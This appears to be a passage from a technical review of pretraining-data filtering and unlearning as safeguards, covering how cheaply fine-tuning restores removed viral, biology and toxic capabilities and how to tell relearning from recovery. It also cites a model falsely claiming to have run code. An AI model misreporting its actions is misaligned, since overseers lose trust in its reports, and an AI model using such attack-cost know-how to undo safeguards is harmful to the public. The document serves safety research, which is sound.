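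The attacker probably needs sequences from the same viral family whose knowledge they want to restore. When the team filtered only some viral families out of the 650-million-parameter models, performance fell on those families and barely changed on the rest. The models seem to have learned each family largely from its own sequences, so training on one would do little to restore another. The team finds this encouraging for proposals to restrict access to the most sensitive data.

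Maiwald's team also tested fine-tuning on data that the filter had allowed. They trained the filtered 3-billion-parameter model to rank mutations correctly, using laboratory measurements from non-viral proteins only. This data was much closer to the excluded subject than the Wikipedia articles used on O'Brien's filtered text models, which had not restored any biology knowledge.

Fine-tuning raised the model's average score on viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. The same fine-tuning closed 33% of the gap on 16 other sets of viral experiments, chosen because they had no close relatives in the fine-tuning data.

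Part of this improvement came from practice at ranking mutations, which also helped the unfiltered model. When both models had the same extra training, the gap between them shrank by about a fifth, from 0.116 to 0.091. This comparison better shows how much of the filter's effect survived. The 63% matters more for the risk of misuse, because an attacker cares how good the model is regardless of why it improved.

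The team gave this same training to a model that had already recovered through the viral attack. On viral proteins, it ended within 0.003 of the unfiltered model. So besides raising a few test scores, the attack made the model respond to new training much as if its data had never been filtered.

### Genome models

Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA sequences instead of protein sequences. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes out of the training data so that the released model would not help people design dangerous human viruses.

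Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on 110 genomes of human-infecting viruses. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on 181 genomes of bacteriophages, which infect bacteria. They measured perplexity, a form of loss that is lower when the model predicts the sequence better. Guessing DNA's four letters with equal probability gives a perplexity of 4.

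Median perplexity on 12 held-out human-virus genomes was 3.83 for the original model, 3.73 for the control and 3.55 for the model fine-tuned on human viruses. These results are from the first version of the paper, in November 2025, which the team revised in March 2026. The difference between the two fine-tuned models was not statistically significant, and even 3.55 is not far below guessing. On the 110 genomes used in the attack, perplexity fell to 2.16. This gap suggests the model mostly memorised those genomes, though the team thinks it may have begun to learn more general patterns.

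The other test measured how well the models could identify mutations that help SARS-CoV-2 evade antibodies. The virus was absent from all of their training data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model fine-tuned on human viruses scored 0.59. The original model and the control did no better than guessing, and a specialised tool scored 0.8. Fine-tuning gave a real but small improvement, and an attacker would be better off using the specialised tool for this task.

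Black and colleagues had no unfiltered model for comparison. They started from the released Evo 2, and making an unfiltered counterpart would have required pretraining the model again with the missing viruses included. Without one, it is unclear whether 0.59 reflects full recovery of the ability that filtering removed or recovery of only a small fraction. They also had to shorten the stretch of DNA that the model reads at once from a million letters to 4,096. This may have damaged the model, so some of the improvement from fine-tuning could come from repairing that damage.

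Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, fine-tuned the same version of Evo 2 on more data. They used all but one species of a viral genus (the group just above species) and tested the model on the missing one. In both genera they tried, the model needed at most 50 steps to predict the missing species as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its pretraining. Fifty steps take 0.72 hours on an H100, which would cost about $3 at the rate Maiwald's team assumed.

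Training on more distant relatives helped much less. When the team left out a whole genus, 1,000 steps of training on the rest of the family reduced perplexity by about 20% in one case, and 2,000 steps made no significant difference in the other. This fits the protein experiment, in which training on one group of viruses helped little with others.

Fine-tuning also improved Evo 2's mutation predictions for human viruses. The average score rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after 28.9 H100-hours, which would cost about $116. Wei and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with ESM-2 rather than with an unfiltered Evo 2. ESM-2's training data included these viruses, and the two models scored similarly. But ESM-2 is a different kind of model trained on proteins, so its score doesn't show how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter. A score of 0.164 is also low, and the team says the model is not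 readily usable for harm.

The filter may have left some of this ability in place. Wei's team trained a linear probe, a simple formula, to predict the effects of viral mutations from Evo 2's internal signals. Without any fine-tuning of Evo 2, the probe scored 0.159. The probe was trained on laboratory data on viral mutations, and it did about two-thirds as well with signals from Llama 3.1 8B, a text model. Still, its higher score with Evo 2 suggests that Evo 2 had learned something relevant from the DNA of other organisms.

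### Why these models make easy targets

The biological data an attacker needs is already public. Databases label sequences by organism, so anyone who knows which viruses a developer excluded can look them up. Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding data out of their estimates for this reason. For text models, though, O'Brien's team expects obtaining good training material to be the main obstacle. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that when the data is public and the weights are open, filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them.

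Model size also matters. The largest of Maiwald's models has less than half as many parameters as O'Brien's text models, and most are far smaller. Evo 2 is about as large as the text models, but neither study of it demonstrated full recovery.

In all three studies, filtering was weak protection because little fine-tuning was needed to undo it. But none of them compared filtering with unlearning, so they don't show which protects better. A protein model that had unlearned viral sequences might also have recovered in a handful of fine-tuning steps, as text models often do.

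### Filtering out toxic and harmful text

Developers also filter pretraining data to make models less abusive or less willing to help with harmful requests. An attacker can undo this filtering with very little fine-tuning data, so public data and small models are not the main problem here.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to build good behaviour into a 1.7-billion-parameter model from the start. They scored web pages for harmfulness and filtered out the unsafe ones. They also had a language model rewrite harmful pages to explain the dangers, which produced 100 billion tokens of new text, and turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses. Finally, they inserted tags marking unsafe passages so that the finished model could avoid text likely to need such a tag. With all these methods combined, the share of attacks that got a harmful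 answer fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, so the drop can't be attributed to filtering alone.

O'Brien and colleagues tested two of Maini's models and found that filtering barely slowed harmful fine-tuning, but circuit breaking was effective on both. In the biology experiments, by contrast, filtering resisted fine-tuning better than circuit breaking did. The fine-tuning on Maini's models ran for only about 1,200 steps, so it doesn't show that circuit breaking would withstand a longer attack.

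Removing toxic text from pretraining data may even make a model harder to control. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, on clean web text plus text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan text made up between 0% and 25% of the mix. Models trained on more of it produced more toxic text without intervention, but were also better at recognising toxicity.

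The team then steered the models by shifting their internal signals away from the direction associated with toxic text. After steering, models trained on some 4chan text were less toxic than models trained on none, as long as the amount of 4chan text wasn't too large. The proposed explanation is that a model trained on few examples of toxicity represents it with much the same signals as unrelated concepts, so a developer can't suppress it without disturbing those concepts too.

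O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models in Li and colleagues' study were sometimes less robust than the unfiltered ones to certain attacks made through the prompt. The study gives little evidence about attackers who change the weights, because Li and colleagues did not try to restore toxicity by fine-tuning. Their steering also takes place while the model is generating text, so anyone running an open-weight model could leave it out.

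### Does the difference between facts and propensities explain the results?

To explain this contrast, O'Brien's team proposed that filtering works against precise knowledge but not against general tendencies. A model can't easily work out a fact if it never read the few documents containing it, but a tendency doesn't depend on any particular document. A model that has learned ordinary English already has the words for an insult, and a model that has learned to follow instructions can follow harmful ones. A few thousand examples are then enough to change which response it tends to give.

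The proposal also accounts for the benefits of training on harmful text. A model has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it, which is easier if it has seen similar material. But a model that doesn't know a laboratory technique can't explain it, even if it doesn't recognise the request as harmful.

The proposal fits the text experiments, but they test it only weakly. The biology models were about four times as large as those from Maini and colleagues and, unlike them, had not been trained as assistants. The filters and the attacks differed too. The scoring also combined the two things that the proposal separates, by giving credit both for trying to comply and for answering correctly and specifically. A fairer experiment would filter one dataset for a body of facts and for a style of behaviour, then run equally long attacks on models of the same size.

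The protein models show that precise knowledge isn't sufficient for durable filtering, though it may be necessary. Viral proteins made up less than 1% of the data, and their sequences are about as precise as knowledge gets. Attacking the models took hundreds of millions of tokens, as the proposal would predict, but the tokens were free and the computing was cheap. For filtering to be durable, the attacker must also have trouble getting the data or paying for the training.

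Predicting the effects of mutations depends partly on details of a particular virus and partly on rules that apply to all proteins. In models with at least 650 million parameters, filtering harmed predictions of fitness, such as how well a virus grows or binds to a cell, more than predictions of whether a mutated protein stays stable. Stability depends more on general chemistry, which a model can learn from non-viral proteins. That would also explain why fine-tuning on permitted data recovered some of the lost ability.

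It might therefore be better to divide cases by how much of a capability the model can learn from the data that remains after filtering. It can learn almost everything it needs to be rude, a fair amount of what it needs to judge a viral mutation, and very little about an obscure experimental result. If so, a developer could estimate in advance how well filtering will work for a subject by training a small model without data on that subject and testing how much it can still do. This test would not show how hard the missing data is to find.

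## Does fine-tuning recover old knowledge or teach it afresh?

Suppose someone fine-tunes an unlearned model on virology papers, and its score on virology questions returns to the original level. The knowledge may have been in the weights all along, or the model may have learned it again from the papers. If the papers contained the answers, the same fine-tuning could raise the score of a model that had never been trained on them, so the restored score doesn't show that the unlearning only hid the knowledge.

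*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) makes this criticism of the usual tests and recommends adding as little new information to the model as possible. Many researchers already fine-tune on only a small part of the unlearned data. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), unlearned models consistently regain much of the lost knowledge this way. Such quick recovery suggests the knowledge was still there, but to be sure, we need to know how quickly a model without that knowledge would learn it.

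### Testing on facts the attacker never used

The held-out-facts test from *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024), which Xiao and colleagues applied to their unlearning methods, avoids most of this problem. An attacker fine-tunes an unlearned model on some of the facts it was meant to forget and tests it on the rest. The facts have to be independent, so that knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the others. For example, learning that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help with guessing when Pac-Man came out. If the model can answer the held-out questions after the attack, the knowledge must have been in its weights before the attack.

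Deeb and Roger define complete removal as

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the answer to a question, θ is the original model's weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For example, suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has fully removed the answer, 1948, the final weights would have been the same, apart from chance, had the true year been 1949. Nobody can calculate the mutual information for a model with billions of weights, so accuracy on the held-out facts serves as an estimate.

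They ran the test on Llama 3 8B with four sets of questions:

- Years: the dates of major events in the 20th century.
- MMLU: general-knowledge questions in ten subject groups. The attacker trained on four groups and tested on a fifth.
- WMDP-Deduped: biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP, without near-duplicates or questions that test a skill.
- Random Birthdays: invented names with random birth years, which the researchers first had to teach the model.

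In each case, the attacker trained on 628 questions and tested on 157. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger unlearned the facts as plain sentences but used multiple-choice questions for the attack and the test. They measured the result as

recovery rate = held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after the attack ÷ held-out accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning

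For the three sets of facts that the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%. The MMLU result is particularly convincing because the training and test questions came from different subjects.

Even when Deeb and Roger applied the unlearning method RMU so strongly that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, the attack recovered most of the dates.

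The recovery rate can overstate how much knowledge fine-tuning restores, because a model that only guesses still gets some questions right. If the original model got 65% of four-choice questions right, a guessing model would score about 25%, which is a recovery rate of 38%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 57%, about 80% of the way from chance to the original score.

On Random Birthdays, RMU's recovery rate was still high, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, guessing would give a rate of about 25%, so these methods had removed most of the information or hidden it too well for the attack to recover. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is more superficial and easier to erase than knowledge from pretraining. Tests that teach a model made-up facts and then remove them may therefore make unlearning look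 more effective than it is.

An earlier version of the paper reported that the attack recovered the birthdays too. A reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to find that some names appeared more than once with different birthdays. After they replaced the duplicates, most of the recovery disappeared for those two methods. So the test is sensitive to small flaws in the list of facts.

### What a low score can mean

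If accuracy on held-out facts stays low after fine-tuning, the knowledge may be gone, or the fine-tuning may have failed to recover it. Fine-tuning on some facts helps recover others only if the unlearning method suppressed them in a similar way. A method that hid each fact separately could pass the test without removing anything.

Deeb and Roger tried to build such a case. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half, so the knowledge had to remain in the first half. They also trained the model to keep other birthdays, so it could not simply stop answering questions about birthdays. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, but the attack quickly raised it to 83%.

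*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) describes a method that makes recovery depend on which facts are retrained. The developer first unlearns one group of facts, A, while preserving another, B, and then unlearns both. In a toy experiment with a simple classifier, retraining on A raised accuracy on B by 0.91, but retraining on B raised accuracy on A by only 0.29. A researcher who retrained only on B could greatly overestimate how much the method had removed. Deeb and Roger used random splits, which make this mistake less likely.

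A damaged model can also give misleading results. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that models unlearned with the methods that looked best before a relearning attack generally regained the most knowledge after it. On Llama 3.1 8B, three unlearned models with severe general damage regained at most about 1 percentage point, but they may still have had the knowledge and been too damaged to use it.

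Gradient ascent did similar damage to another model, Zephyr 7B, but accuracy on the forget domain rose by 16.5 points during the attack. General accuracy also rose, from 26% to 55%, so part of the gain on the forget domain probably came from repairing the model's ability to answer any question.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher has 1,000 independent facts about viruses, each with a four-choice question, and three models of the same design. The first was trained on all the data, the second is a copy of the first that has unlearned virology, and the third was trained on filtered data. The researcher fine-tunes each model on the questions for 500 of the facts and tests it on both halves. As a check, the researcher also fine-tunes a fresh copy of each model on 500 multiple-choice questions about unrelated subjects.

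| Model | Held-out facts, before | Held-out facts, after unrelated questions | Training facts, after virus facts | Held-out facts, after virus facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 60% | 64% | 97% | 65% |
| Unlearned | 27% | 33% | 96% | 61% |
| Filtered | 27% | 31% | 95% | 31% |

All three models do well on the facts they trained on. A test that used only those facts would make the attack on the filtered model look like a complete success, even though the model has only memorised 500 answers.

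Fine-tuning raises the unlearned model's accuracy on held-out facts from 27% to 61%, nearly as high as the unfiltered model's, so most of its knowledge was hidden. The filtered model gains 4 points, and fine-tuning it on unrelated questions produces the same gain, which suggests that the improvement comes from familiarity with the format. With 500 questions, the standard error is about 2 points, so even this gain could be partly chance.

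Suppose the filtered model had reached 45% on the held-out facts after training on virus facts, but still only 31% after training on the unrelated questions. Format practice couldn't explain the extra 14 points. Either the held-out facts would have overlapped with the training facts, or the training would have taught the model enough general virology to rule out some wrong answers. Both would be new learning that carried over to the held-out questions. The unlearned model's 61% would then be only 16 points higher than new learning could explain, instead of 30.

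If the unlearned model had instead reached 60% after training on unrelated questions, format would not explain the gain, because the filtered model gained so little from the same training. O'Brien and colleagues found this kind of evidence when training on WikiText restored the circuit-broken models but not the filtered ones.

The filtered model is a valuable control because it shows how much of the gain comes from teaching and practice. But it requires a second pretraining run, and most models have no filtered counterpart. The held-out-facts test doesn't need a filtered model if the facts are independent. Deeb and Roger checked for this in Random Birthdays by attacking a model that had never seen any of the birthdays. Its best held-out score was 31.2%, not far above chance.

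### How much does practice with the format contribute?

Extra multiple-choice practice raised the scores of O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered and weakly filtered models by only about 2 points each, which left the gap between them at just under 10 points. But both models had already had a lot of practice, because their annealing data included 8.4 billion tokens from Flan, a collection of instructions and answers that contains many multiple-choice questions. A model without this practice might gain much more from its first few hundred questions, so we can't assume the same gain for other models, but the same experiment could be run on them.

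Practice with biology text may also raise a model's scores without teaching it the missing facts, and this effect is harder to rule out. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to rewrite biology papers with false information, hoping to make the correct facts harder to learn later. Training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores instead. The papers should not have taught the models correct answers, so the researchers suspect that the training made them more attuned to biology and better at exploiting patterns in the questions. An attack that uses real papers could have the same effect, in addition to any facts the model learns from them.

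The papers used in the 305-million-token attack came from the same source as the test questions, so it is hard to tell what the filtered models learned from them. Scores may have risen because the models learned facts from the papers, learned general biology, got better at guessing or recovered knowledge that the filter had missed. Testing the models on facts that aren't in the papers would help separate these explanations.

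### Measuring elicitation and teaching in bits

Fine-tuning can bring out a capability the model already has, which researchers call elicitation, or add a new one, which they call teaching. Elicitation should need less information than teaching. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much information is needed.

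Their method treats a model's loss as a number of bits. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of p, its loss is −log₂ p. An answer with a probability of 25% costs 2 bits, and one with a probability of 100% costs nothing. Excess description length (EDL) adds up how much worse the model did during training than it does at the end:

EDL = sum over training examples of (ℓᵢ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model first trains on it, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples.

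In a hypothetical example, two models both start at a loss of 2 bits per answer and finish at 0.5. The first already has the skill and needs only ten examples to start using it, so its EDL is about 10 × 1.5 = 15 bits. The second has to learn the skill. Its loss falls steadily over 2,000 examples, averaging 0.75 bits above its final level, so its EDL is 2,000 × 0.75 = 1,500 bits. Both models have the same loss before and after fine-tuning, but the second took in 100 times as much information.

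Donoway and colleagues measured differences of this size. When they first taught models a skill, such as multiplication in one notation, the information needed for a related task fell by a factor of 10 to 100. This is good evidence that the difference comes from prior knowledge, because the researchers added that knowledge themselves. As a control, they shuffled the answers, and EDL fell to almost zero because the models could learn nothing that would help with new examples.

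Donoway and colleagues also measured EDL per trainable parameter. LoRA and similar methods fall behind full fine-tuning once the few parameters they train have to hold too much information. This happened at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicitation and at more than 1 bit per parameter for teaching. The researchers have no theory yet that explains these values.

Other papers from this line of work show that elicitation can require very little information or very few trained parameters. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits from a single example can sometimes unlock much of a model's best performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 paper led by Donoway, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands, a tiny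 fraction of a model with billions of parameters, closed 95% of it.

This suggests a test that deliberately limits the fine-tuning. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to behaviour in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. The open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. The researchers trained it on examples of this behaviour and, separately, on examples of two behaviours that an extensive search had never found in the model, angry outbursts and advice to take hard drugs.

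When researchers updated only 5% of the parameters in a LoRA adapter, false claims about code reached 64% of the level that training the whole adapter produced, while the other two behaviours didn't appear at all. When they trained all the parameters, the model learned all three behaviours. A powerful attack is therefore a poor way to find out what a model already had. Updating only a few parameters isn't always reliable, though. When the researchers gave five models different hidden behaviours, this method failed to pick out the one trained to leave tasks unfinished.

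Roland and colleagues use a small fixed attack for the same reason. Fine-tuning on so little text should undo a safeguard that only suppresses knowledge, but it can't teach much to a model that lacks the knowledge. The model could still learn something from the attack, since the attack text and the test text cover the same subject.

### Where the distinction breaks down

EDL is better suited to measuring skills than lists of facts. If a filtered model memorises the answers to 500 independent four-choice questions, it learns up to 1,000 bits, but it still needs about 2 bits to encode the answer to each new question. Its EDL is therefore close to zero, as it would be if the answers were random. Dangerous knowledge probably combines general skills with many specific facts, so the 10- to 100-fold difference that Donoway and colleagues found for skills may not apply.

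The held-out-facts test works for isolated facts but not for an ability such as programming, where practice on one problem helps with the next. Even facts that are independent of one another are hard to find. Deeb and Roger started with 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity and kept only 785. They had to filter so strictly that most of the discarded questions were probably usable.

Arbitrary codes are one source of more independent facts. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the identifiers of 400 terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for describing what genes do, and withheld 400 others. Before training, they sampled varied answers from the model to find identifiers it could produce only some of the time. This can reveal some hidden knowledge without fine-tuning. However, testing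 recall of these codes shows little about how well a model can reason about biology, which matters more for misuse.

A filter may miss some documents, leaving the model with faint knowledge of the dangerous subject. Fine-tuning then both strengthens that knowledge and adds to it, and no single score can neatly separate the old knowledge from the new.

An attacker has no reason to care whether fine-tuning recovered old knowledge or taught it afresh. Only the total effort the attack takes matters to a developer deciding whether a safeguard is strong enough.

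### Why it still matters for the cost of an attack

The distinction helps predict that cost. When knowledge is merely hidden, fine-tuning on a small sample of it can bring back the rest. Deeb and Roger's attack used 628 questions up to six times each, which is less than 400,000 tokens at an assumed 100 tokens per question. One run on an 8-billion-parameter model would cost about 6 cents at the prices used earlier. The 305-million-token attack on the filtered models cost roughly 700 times as much.

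The two attacks had different aims and measures of success, so this ratio doesn't show how much stronger filtering is. But the amount of fine-tuning needed to recover hidden knowledge depends mainly on how the developer suppressed it, and need not grow much with the amount of knowledge. Teaching a model knowledge it never had takes more fine-tuning as the attacker adds facts and skills.

The attacks also differ in what the attacker has to know already. If a model's knowledge is only hidden, an attacker who fine-tunes it on 628 facts may recover thousands of others that they never had. A filtered model learns only what is in the attacker's training text and what it can infer from that text. The attacker therefore needs text on everything they want the model to know, just as the attacker on a filtered protein model needs sequences from the right viral family.

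## Why would knowledge never learned be harder to restore than knowledge suppressed?

The usual explanation is that fine-tuning leaves the skills from pretraining mostly intact and adds a small change that stops the model from using some of them. To restore a suppressed skill, an attacker only has to undo that change. If the skill was left out of pretraining, the attacker has to teach it to the model. There is good evidence that suppression is easy to undo. The evidence on how hard it is to teach a missing skill is more mixed, and the difficulty depends on what else the model knows.

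### A thin change over an intact skill

Jain, Kirk and colleagues proposed this idea in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) and called the added change a wrapper. If a pretrained model computes f(x) from an input x, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where g is a small function that fine-tuning added, so removing g brings back the old skill.

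They tested this on small networks with artificial tasks, so that they knew exactly what each model had learned. In the main experiment, they pretrained a model to count how often a letter, usually a, appeared in a string, then fine-tuned it to count b's. In some versions, every string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one.

That seems to be roughly what it did. When Jain and colleagues deleted 5 to 15 of the network's neurons, the model got better at counting a's again and worse at counting b's. A linear probe could still read the number of a's from the model's internal signals.

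The strings gave the model an easy shortcut, so this experiment shows only that the changes from fine-tuning can be superficial, not that they always are. The old skill survived well when the learning rate for fine-tuning was a hundredth of the pretraining rate, but in some cases it deteriorated at a tenth.

Another of their experiments comes closer to comparing suppression with filtering. They trained language models on simple children's stories, some with plot twists, and then fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists. Next, they trained these suppressed models to write twists again, and gave the same training to a filtered model, which had never seen a story with a twist. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for the two suppressed models that started at the same level as the filtered model.

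| Model | Before | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |
| Twists suppressed, version 1 | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists suppressed, version 2 | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |

The suppressed models were ahead at 30 and 300 steps, but the filtered model had caught up by 3,000. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests each test used only about 16 stories. If so, a gap such as 56% versus 31% could be partly due to chance. The loss measurements are more convincing. The suppressed models' loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the filtered model never reached.

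In a full-sized language model, the change from unlearning looks less like a small patch. Xiao and colleagues, who found that unlearning mostly alters a few dominant components of a model's activations, used two measures for each component vₖ:

change ratio = |(h_u − h_o) · vₖ| ÷ sum of the same quantity over all components

recovery ratio = (h_u − h_r) · vₖ ÷ (h_u − h_o) · vₖ

Here h_o is the original activation, h_u the activation after unlearning and h_r the activation after an attack. A recovery ratio of 1 means that the attack completely reversed the change along that component. In the paper's simplified mathematical model, the square of the change along a component is roughly proportional to the component's variance. Unlearning therefore changes activations most along the high-variance components, where fine-tuning also reverses the change fastest.

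This would explain why training on some forgotten facts brings back others. Many texts share the dominant directions, so an attacker can reverse the change by training on any of those texts, without having the forgotten facts.

### How far the weights have moved

Another version of the explanation is about how far unlearning moves a model's weights. If it barely moves them, a little fine-tuning can move them back. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Dormant to Deleted*, using image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch without the unwanted data.

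Their main experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures in ten classes. They made a network unlearn 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes, which networks often misclassify unless trained on them. A network trained without these pictures classified slightly under half of them correctly.

Several unlearning methods, including a version of circuit breaking, reduced accuracy on the 500 pictures to about the same level. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned each network on only the other pictures. Accuracy on the 500 rose to nearly 100% in the unlearned networks but stayed just under 50% in the retrained one. The information must already have been in the unlearned networks.

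They measured the distance between the original weights θ₀ and the unlearned weights θᵤ as

d = ‖θᵤ − θ₀‖

which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. They also tested the networks on the straight line between the two:

θ(t) = (1 − t) × θ₀ + t × θᵤ, for t between 0 and 1

If accuracy collapses partway along the line, there is a barrier between the networks. If it stays high, they are linearly connected.

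The methods that were easiest to reverse had changed the weights least. A barrier separated the original network from the retrained one, but not from a network treated with SCRUB, one of the easily reversed methods.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested whether moving a network's weights farther from their original values makes it more resistant to fine-tuning. One method they designed adds random noise to every weight and then retrains the network on the data it should keep. Another rewards distance from the original weights directly. Both resisted fine-tuning much better than the earlier methods. A third method created a high barrier but moved the weights less, and it resisted less well, so distance seems to be the better predictor. The most resistant networks also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures.

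Distance can't be the whole explanation, though. Reordering the neurons in a network's hidden layers, along with their connections, can move the weights far from where they started without changing what the network computes. SpecDef, the defence by Rosati and colleagues that enlarges parts of the weight matrices and then cancels the effect, also changes weights greatly without removing any knowledge. How hard knowledge is to restore probably depends on whether the movement destroys it, as random noise can. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) takes this further by repeatedly blending a model's weights with random ones. After enough rounds, the weights resemble those of an untrained network.

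### The slope around an unlearned model

How easily an attacker can undo unlearning also depends on how quickly the model's behaviour changes as its weights move. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, introduced the version of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) that Xiao and colleagues later tested. Its objective is

minimise over θ: [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_f(θ + δ)] + λ × L_r(θ)

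L_f is the unlearning loss, which is low when the model has forgotten the forget set, and L_r is the ordinary loss on the retain set. The change δ stands for an attack that moves the weights by at most ρ. For a small ρ, the bracketed term is approximately

L_f(θ) + ρ × ‖∇L_f(θ)‖

The gradient ∇L_f measures how steeply the unlearning loss changes with the weights, so the extra term penalises steepness. In plots, the loss on the forget set was sharp around a model unlearned with NPO and much smoother after adding SAM.

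Fan and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr 7B on a few examples from the forget set. The table shows their scores converted to accuracy on WMDP-Bio.

| Attack | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% |
| 20 examples, once | 43% | 30% |
| 20 examples, three times | 63% | 41% |
| 60 examples, once | 63% | 55% |

SAM lowered accuracy on MMLU slightly, from 44% to 42%. One of the two larger attacks trained on 60 different examples, and the other trained on 20 examples three times each. They worked equally well against NPO alone, but the first worked much better against SAM.

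SAM delays recovery, but 60 examples overcame much of the protection. This is consistent with its objective, which considers only attacks that move the weights by up to ρ. Raising ρ is not a simple fix, because Fan and colleagues found that too large a value interfered with unlearning. With image classifiers, SAM's benefit varied by unlearning method. In one relearning test in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025), SAM reduced the rise in accuracy from 13.1 to 8.3 percentage points for one method, but only from 8.6 to 8.5 for another.

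### Copying a model into fresh weights

Resistance might come from a model's weights or from how it behaves before the attack. To separate the two, a researcher needs models that behave alike but have different weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, created them through distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's probabilities for the next token. The training minimises

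KL = sum over tokens of p × log(p / q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. The result is zero when the two models give identical probabilities.

They used two pairs of models:

- **Language:** an unfiltered model with 100 million parameters trained on about 1 billion tokens each of English and Korean. The filtered model saw only the English.
- **Arithmetic:** an unfiltered model with 300 million parameters trained on about 100 million tokens of English text and arithmetic. The filtered model's training left out multiplication and division.

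In each pair, Lee and colleagues trained two student models to match the filtered model's outputs. One started from the unfiltered model's weights and the other from random weights. Both matched the outputs very closely.

They then fine-tuned the teacher and both students on the missing subject for 500 steps. This took about 8 million tokens for Korean and 2 million for arithmetic. They tried ten learning rates and used the attacker's best result at each point. The student that started from the unfiltered weights relearned quickly, while the one that started from random weights relearned about as slowly as the filtered model.

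This is the strongest evidence for the explanation. All three models gave almost the same answers before the attack, so the difference must have come from their weights. An unlearning method can therefore imitate a filtered model's outputs almost perfectly and still leave the knowledge easy to recover.

A developer using unlearning normally has no filtered model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore unlearned the subject from the unfiltered model and distilled the result into a randomly initialized network. For the unlearning, they tried gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model to give every token an equal probability on the forget set. The last method raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, but the loss on English only from 4.94 to 4.99.

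With all three methods, distillation made the model slower to relearn, and some students were nearly as slow as the filtered model. The gain was smallest for RMU in arithmetic, where the teacher was already weak. The RMU teacher got 62% of addition and subtraction problems right, against 80% for the equal-probability teacher.

The student models were given Korean text during distillation, but they were trained to copy a teacher that could no longer predict it. Here, exposure to the text seems to have mattered less than learning to predict it. A model may still learn something from text it isn't trained to predict, as the gap between loss masking and token removal in Rathi and Radford's tests suggests.

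### Partly random weights, and the cost

Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. They call this method UNDO. The damaged weights are

θ = (1 − α) × θᵤ + α × β × N

where θᵤ is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, α sets how much of the old weights to replace and β scales the noise. They distilled each damaged model until it regained 95% of its teacher's performance on the retained subject, or had gone once through the pretraining data.

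More damage produced more resistance. In language, resistance rose roughly in line with α, starting from values as low as 0.2. In arithmetic, α had to reach about 0.55 before resistance increased substantially. This pattern supports the explanation. However, the more damaged models were also distilled more, so damage wasn't the only difference between them.

The noise mattered less than expected. Shrinking the weights without adding noise also worked, even though it preserves their relative sizes. Perhaps shrinking makes the old knowledge easier for later training to overwrite, but the experiments don't test this.

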